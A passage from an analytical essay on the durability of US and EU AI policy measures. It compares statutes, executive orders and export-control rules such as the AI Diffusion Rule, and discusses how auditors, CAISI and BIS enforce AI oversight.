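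Measures usually reach the ballot in places where people are already angry, so the 40 of 41 result does not come from a fair sample of American towns. A vote against a data centre also does not show support for audits or incident reports, since many of the same people might oppose a warehouse that used as much power.

The two groups of opponents also have different legal positions. A company needs local permission to build, so a town can stop it by refusing. People who want federal rules for frontier models have to get past every veto point in Washington, and companies can keep releasing models in the meantime.

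## Does the legal form decide how long a measure lasts?

Opponents of California's SB 53 would need a new vote in the state legislature, a court ruling or a federal law to overturn it. President Trump revoked President Biden's main AI policy with a signature on the day he took office. This suggests that statutes last longer than executive measures. The table compares eight measures, with days in force counted up to 9 December 2026.

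| Measure | Legal form | Adopted | Withdrawn, or present status | Days in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Federal statute | 13 August 2018 | In force | 3,040 |
| Chip rule | Agency rule | 7 October 2022 | In force, with changes | 1,524 |
| Biden's AI order | Executive order | 30 October 2023 | Revoked 20 January 2025 | 448 |
| EU AI Act | EU law | 13 June 2024 | In force since 1 August 2024 | 860 |
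| AI Diffusion Rule | Agency rule | 15 January 2025 | Unenforced from 13 May 2025; mostly rescinded 19 November 2026 | 673 on paper; main duties never applied |
| SB 53 | State statute | 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 342 |
| Affiliates Rule | Agency rule | 29 September 2025 | Suspended 10 November 2025 | 42 |
| Order on Anthropic's models | Letter to one company | 12 June 2026 | Lifted 30 June 2026 | 18 |

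All three statutes are still in force, compared with one of the five executive measures. But the statutes have been tested less. SB 53 has been in force for less time than Biden's order was, and the same party has governed California throughout. The Export Control Reform Act has survived two changes of party in the White House, but it gives presidents power, so they have had little reason to ask Congress to repeal it. The EU's AI Act is still law, but in May 2026 negotiators agreed to postpone its duties on high-risk uses, which had not yet taken effect.

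### Biden's order and what outlived it

Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to tell the Commerce Department when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected its weights and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³. Most of the order's other provisions told federal agencies to write guidelines and reports. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have required the companies to report quarterly, but did not finalize it before Biden left office.

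Trump could repeal the order without anyone else's agreement, and the 2024 Republican platform had promised to do so because the order "hinders AI Innovation", as the Carnegie Endowment noted in an article shortly before he took office.

Commerce had set up a testing office to help carry out the order, and the office survived. Trump's officials renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and a year later they relied on its tests in the dispute over Anthropic's models. An office that has specialists and already works with developers is useful to a new administration, even one that rejects the policy that created the office.

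### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Diffusion Rule five days before Biden left office. The Carnegie Endowment's article, based on dozens of interviews, describes three strategies that people in Washington had been debating. Supporters of control wanted to keep the best chips and models among close allies, partly because a host government could seize a data centre or steal from it. Supporters of diffusion, mostly in business, wanted American technology to become established abroad before Chinese suppliers could compete. A third group wanted to trade access for concessions.

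The rule contained something for each group. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes its three tiers of countries:

- Eighteen allies, including Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, were exempt from the limits on chips.
- About 120 other countries faced caps on how many chips they could import.
- Adversaries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, could not buy the chips.

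For most countries in the middle tier, the cap was 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A government could double its cap by signing a security agreement with Washington. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count towards the cap. Large American cloud companies could apply for general permission to build abroad, but would have had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

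BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also created the first American export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, unless a more powerful model's weights were already public. Developers could still publish their own weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* adds that the rule set security requirements for storing advanced chips.

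Nvidia was the most prominent critic, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and supply chains. Microsoft also objected to the caps, as did governments in the middle tier, which included Poland, Switzerland and India. Anthropic supported the rule but wanted changes. It sells access to models and buys computing power, so it had less to lose than Nvidia from limits on foreign chip sales.

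The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, quotes another official complaint, that the rule was "overly complex, overly bureaucratic". Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce the rule, and the agency promised a replacement.

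BIS had not repealed anything, and a press release cannot change the Code of Federal Regulations. According to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025), an adviser to small exporters told a government advisory committee a month later that the safest course was still "to comply with the rules as they are published", and pointed out that the same officials were promising tougher export enforcement. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* compared the decision to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one, because no other American export control would stop cloud companies from renting chips to Chinese AI developers.

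In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal agencies for Congress, decided that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect a year after BIS had decided to stop enforcing it. Commerce argued that it had only begun to repeal the rule. GAO agreed, but found that the decision to stop enforcing the rule was final, applied to every exporter and removed their duties in practice. That decision therefore counted as a rule itself, and Commerce should have sent it to Congress.

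On 19 November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps and the control on model weights, as part of its rule on remote access. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips and a licence exception for making them. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the remote access rule the first policy response to the scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The administration had returned to one of Biden's aims, limiting Chinese companies' use of American chips in third countries, but without caps on 120 countries.

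### Why the chip rule of 2022 survived

During Biden's presidency, BIS issued both the 2022 chip rule and the Diffusion Rule as interim final rules under the 2018 Act. Trump could have dropped either, so their shared legal form can't explain why he kept only the first.

Bipartisan support explains how long a measure lasts better than its legal form does. The 2022 rule targeted China, and Trump's first administration had started using chip controls against Huawei. The Diffusion Rule also restricted American sales to friendly countries, which gave it more opponents without adding much support among Republicans.

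Sunk costs may also have helped the 2022 rule survive. It was 27 months old when Trump returned to office, and companies had redesigned chips and trained staff to comply. A company can't recover that money if the government repeals the rule, so it gains less from repeal than it would have gained from stopping the rule at the start. But it keeps losing sales every year the rule is in force. If Nvidia had spent $50 million on compliance and was losing $5 billion a year in sales, the $50 million would hardly have discouraged it from lobbying for repeal. Companies had also spent money on reporting under Biden's order, but that spending did not save the order.

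The Affiliates Rule shows the limits of bipartisan support. It targeted Chinese companies, Trump's officials wrote it, and Democrats later tried to restore it. It still lasted only 42 days because China had rare earths to bargain with. Support in both parties seems to protect a control from a change of government better than from foreign retaliation. There are too few cases to tell how much sunk costs also helped controls last, and both explanations apply to the 2022 rule.

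The 2022 rule was also less durable than the 1,524 days suggest. The licence requirement stayed in force after the presidency changed parties, but BIS ended the near-ban on some chips in January 2026.

### A number in the law or a decision by an official

With a fixed computing threshold, developers know in advance whether a law covers them. SB 53's sponsors used its computing and revenue thresholds to reassure start-ups and universities. The thresholds were also part of a compromise in which large developers accepted disclosure requirements but kept control over model releases.

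The drawback of a compute threshold is that it goes out of date. At the lowest rate of improvement in training methods that Barnett cites, a factor of 3 a year, a model as capable as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in late 2023 would need only about 3.7 × 10²⁴ by late 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* argues for flexible export controls because static ones can become irrelevant or harmful as chips and models change.

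Trump's order of 2 June 2026 instead relies on the National Security Agency's classified hacking tests. These tests measure the danger more directly, and officials can change them without changing the order. Developers probably found a secret threshold easier to accept because they could decline the review. If the review became compulsory, they would have good reason to object to a duty whose limits they could not see.

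The EU combines the two methods, because the European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold or designate a model that falls below it. The Diffusion Rule's exemption for models weaker than the best public model adjusted automatically, though officials would have had to agree on which was stronger.

### Expiry dates

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless it is renewed, so its opponents only have to wait. The AI Overwatch Act's ban on Blackwell sales would last at least 18 months, which makes it easier for Nvidia's allies to accept but gives Nvidia a date to plan and lobby for. The three-year limits in the Great American AI Act draft would have given developers uniform rules and eventually returned the states' powers, but Congress would have had to debate the issue again.

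The suspension of the Affiliates Rule has an expiry date, so the control will return if BIS does not act in time. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved that date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) connects the extension to the truce with China, which announced a matching step. Beijing extended its suspension of a ban on sending goods with military uses to 16 American organisations by two months, though exporters must still apply for licences, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

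Short suspensions let each government retaliate quickly if the other breaks the bargain. They also burden companies, because an exporter must either check now who owns each of its Chinese customers, for a rule that may not return, or risk having to rush the checks in January.

### Letters and published rules

When a government publishes a rule, anyone can see what it decided and who got an exception. The November 2026 rule, for instance, exempts some buyers with American headquarters. But companies can also use a published threshold to design chips that fall just below it, as Nvidia did with the H20.

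A letter avoids that problem but leaves other companies unsure whether they face the same restrictions. Mayer Brown warned that under a broad reading of the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, any company offering AI tools that find software flaws could need licences for its foreign users. Under a narrower reading, BIS was concerned only with the models' ability to help attackers. Other developers had no official text to establish which reading was correct.

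Informal advice from BIS could reduce this uncertainty, but *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department is emphasising enforcement and engaging less with industry.

### Congress's power to review

The 2018 Act gives Commerce wide discretion over export licences. Congress accepted that it would often learn of decisions afterwards, in return for speed and flexibility. Robbins, Schmitz and Larson report in *Commerce Department under pressure for delaying export controls on Nvidia chips* (2026) that the department cleared Chinese companies to handle Nvidia's chips despite security concerns from cabinet officials and intelligence agencies.

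The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a general check on such discretion. An agency must send each new rule to both chambers and to GAO, and Congress can then cancel the rule through a special procedure that avoids the Senate's 60-vote requirement. In March 2026 Elizabeth Warren and six other Democratic senators used this procedure in *S. J. RES. 112* (2026), which would restore the Affiliates Rule by canceling its suspension.

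The president can veto such a resolution, and will usually want to if his own administration wrote the rule. The procedure is therefore most useful just after a change of government, when a new president is happy to let Congress cancel a predecessor's rules. It is a poor way to stop a sitting president from relaxing a control.

The chip provisions in the pending defence bill would give Congress a stronger role. That could make controls last longer, but would also make it harder for a president to bargain over them, because China would have less reason to trust a promise that Congress could overturn.

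### Government testers or paid auditors

The White House Accord of September 2026 relies on outside auditors that the developers hire and pay. The developers avoided binding government tests, and the administration got a promise of outside checks without asking Congress for money or a new law. Auditing can also begin before a government office is large enough to examine every company.

Auditors paid by the developers they audit have a conflict of interest. If an auditor earns $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years, a harsh report could cost it $10 million. With a 10 percent chance that an ignored flaw is discovered, honesty would be more profitable only if discovery cost the auditor more than $100 million. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities. A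 government could reduce the conflict by assigning auditors to developers or by preventing developers from dismissing them, but the Accord does neither.

Government testers don't depend on developers for fees and can use classified information about threats. The SAFE AI Act would put such testers inside AI companies. But government testers have political superiors, and CAISI belongs to the same department that ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. A developer might reasonably worry that officials would use test results selectively in a dispute. The bill's opponents can also object that taxpayers would have to fund work that developers now pay for.

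### What BIS and CAISI can handle

Even when a statute sets an agency's budget, the agency can be left short if the executive refuses to spend the money. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in early 2025. That March, the White House budget office withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for it, or 10.5 percent of its total budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Susan Collins and Patty Murray, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate's spending committee, challenged the administration's authority to release only part of the emergency money in the same law.

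The agency handled roughly 33,000 licence applications in 2019, or about 130 each working day. Exporters have more recently complained of long delays. Khalid (2026), in *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing*, cites an August 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, in which 82 percent of companies with delayed applications said a Chinese or other foreign supplier could fill the order. The council has a reason to emphasize the damage because it represents companies that want to sell to China. But if the figure is roughly right, many of these delays cost American companies sales without depriving China of much.

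BIS may have problems besides staff and money, and more inspectors would not help much if their superiors ignored what they found. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reports that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Howard Lutnick and alleged failures to act on evidence of smuggling.

The remote-access rule will soon test the agency. BIS has little experience of judging rented computing power, which it had long treated as outside export controls, as the law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres already above the computing threshold have 90 days from the rule's effective date, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The ordinary review of an application can take 90 days, so an operator that spent two weeks preparing its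 application could miss the deadline even if officials kept to the legal timetable.

CAISI is far smaller, with a yearly budget of $15 million. That would pay for 50 specialists at $300,000 each, with nothing left for computing power. Placing eight testers at each of the six companies in the Accord would take 48 people, so CAISI could hardly do what the SAFE AI Act would require without a budget increase like the one the sponsors of the Great American AI Act wanted.
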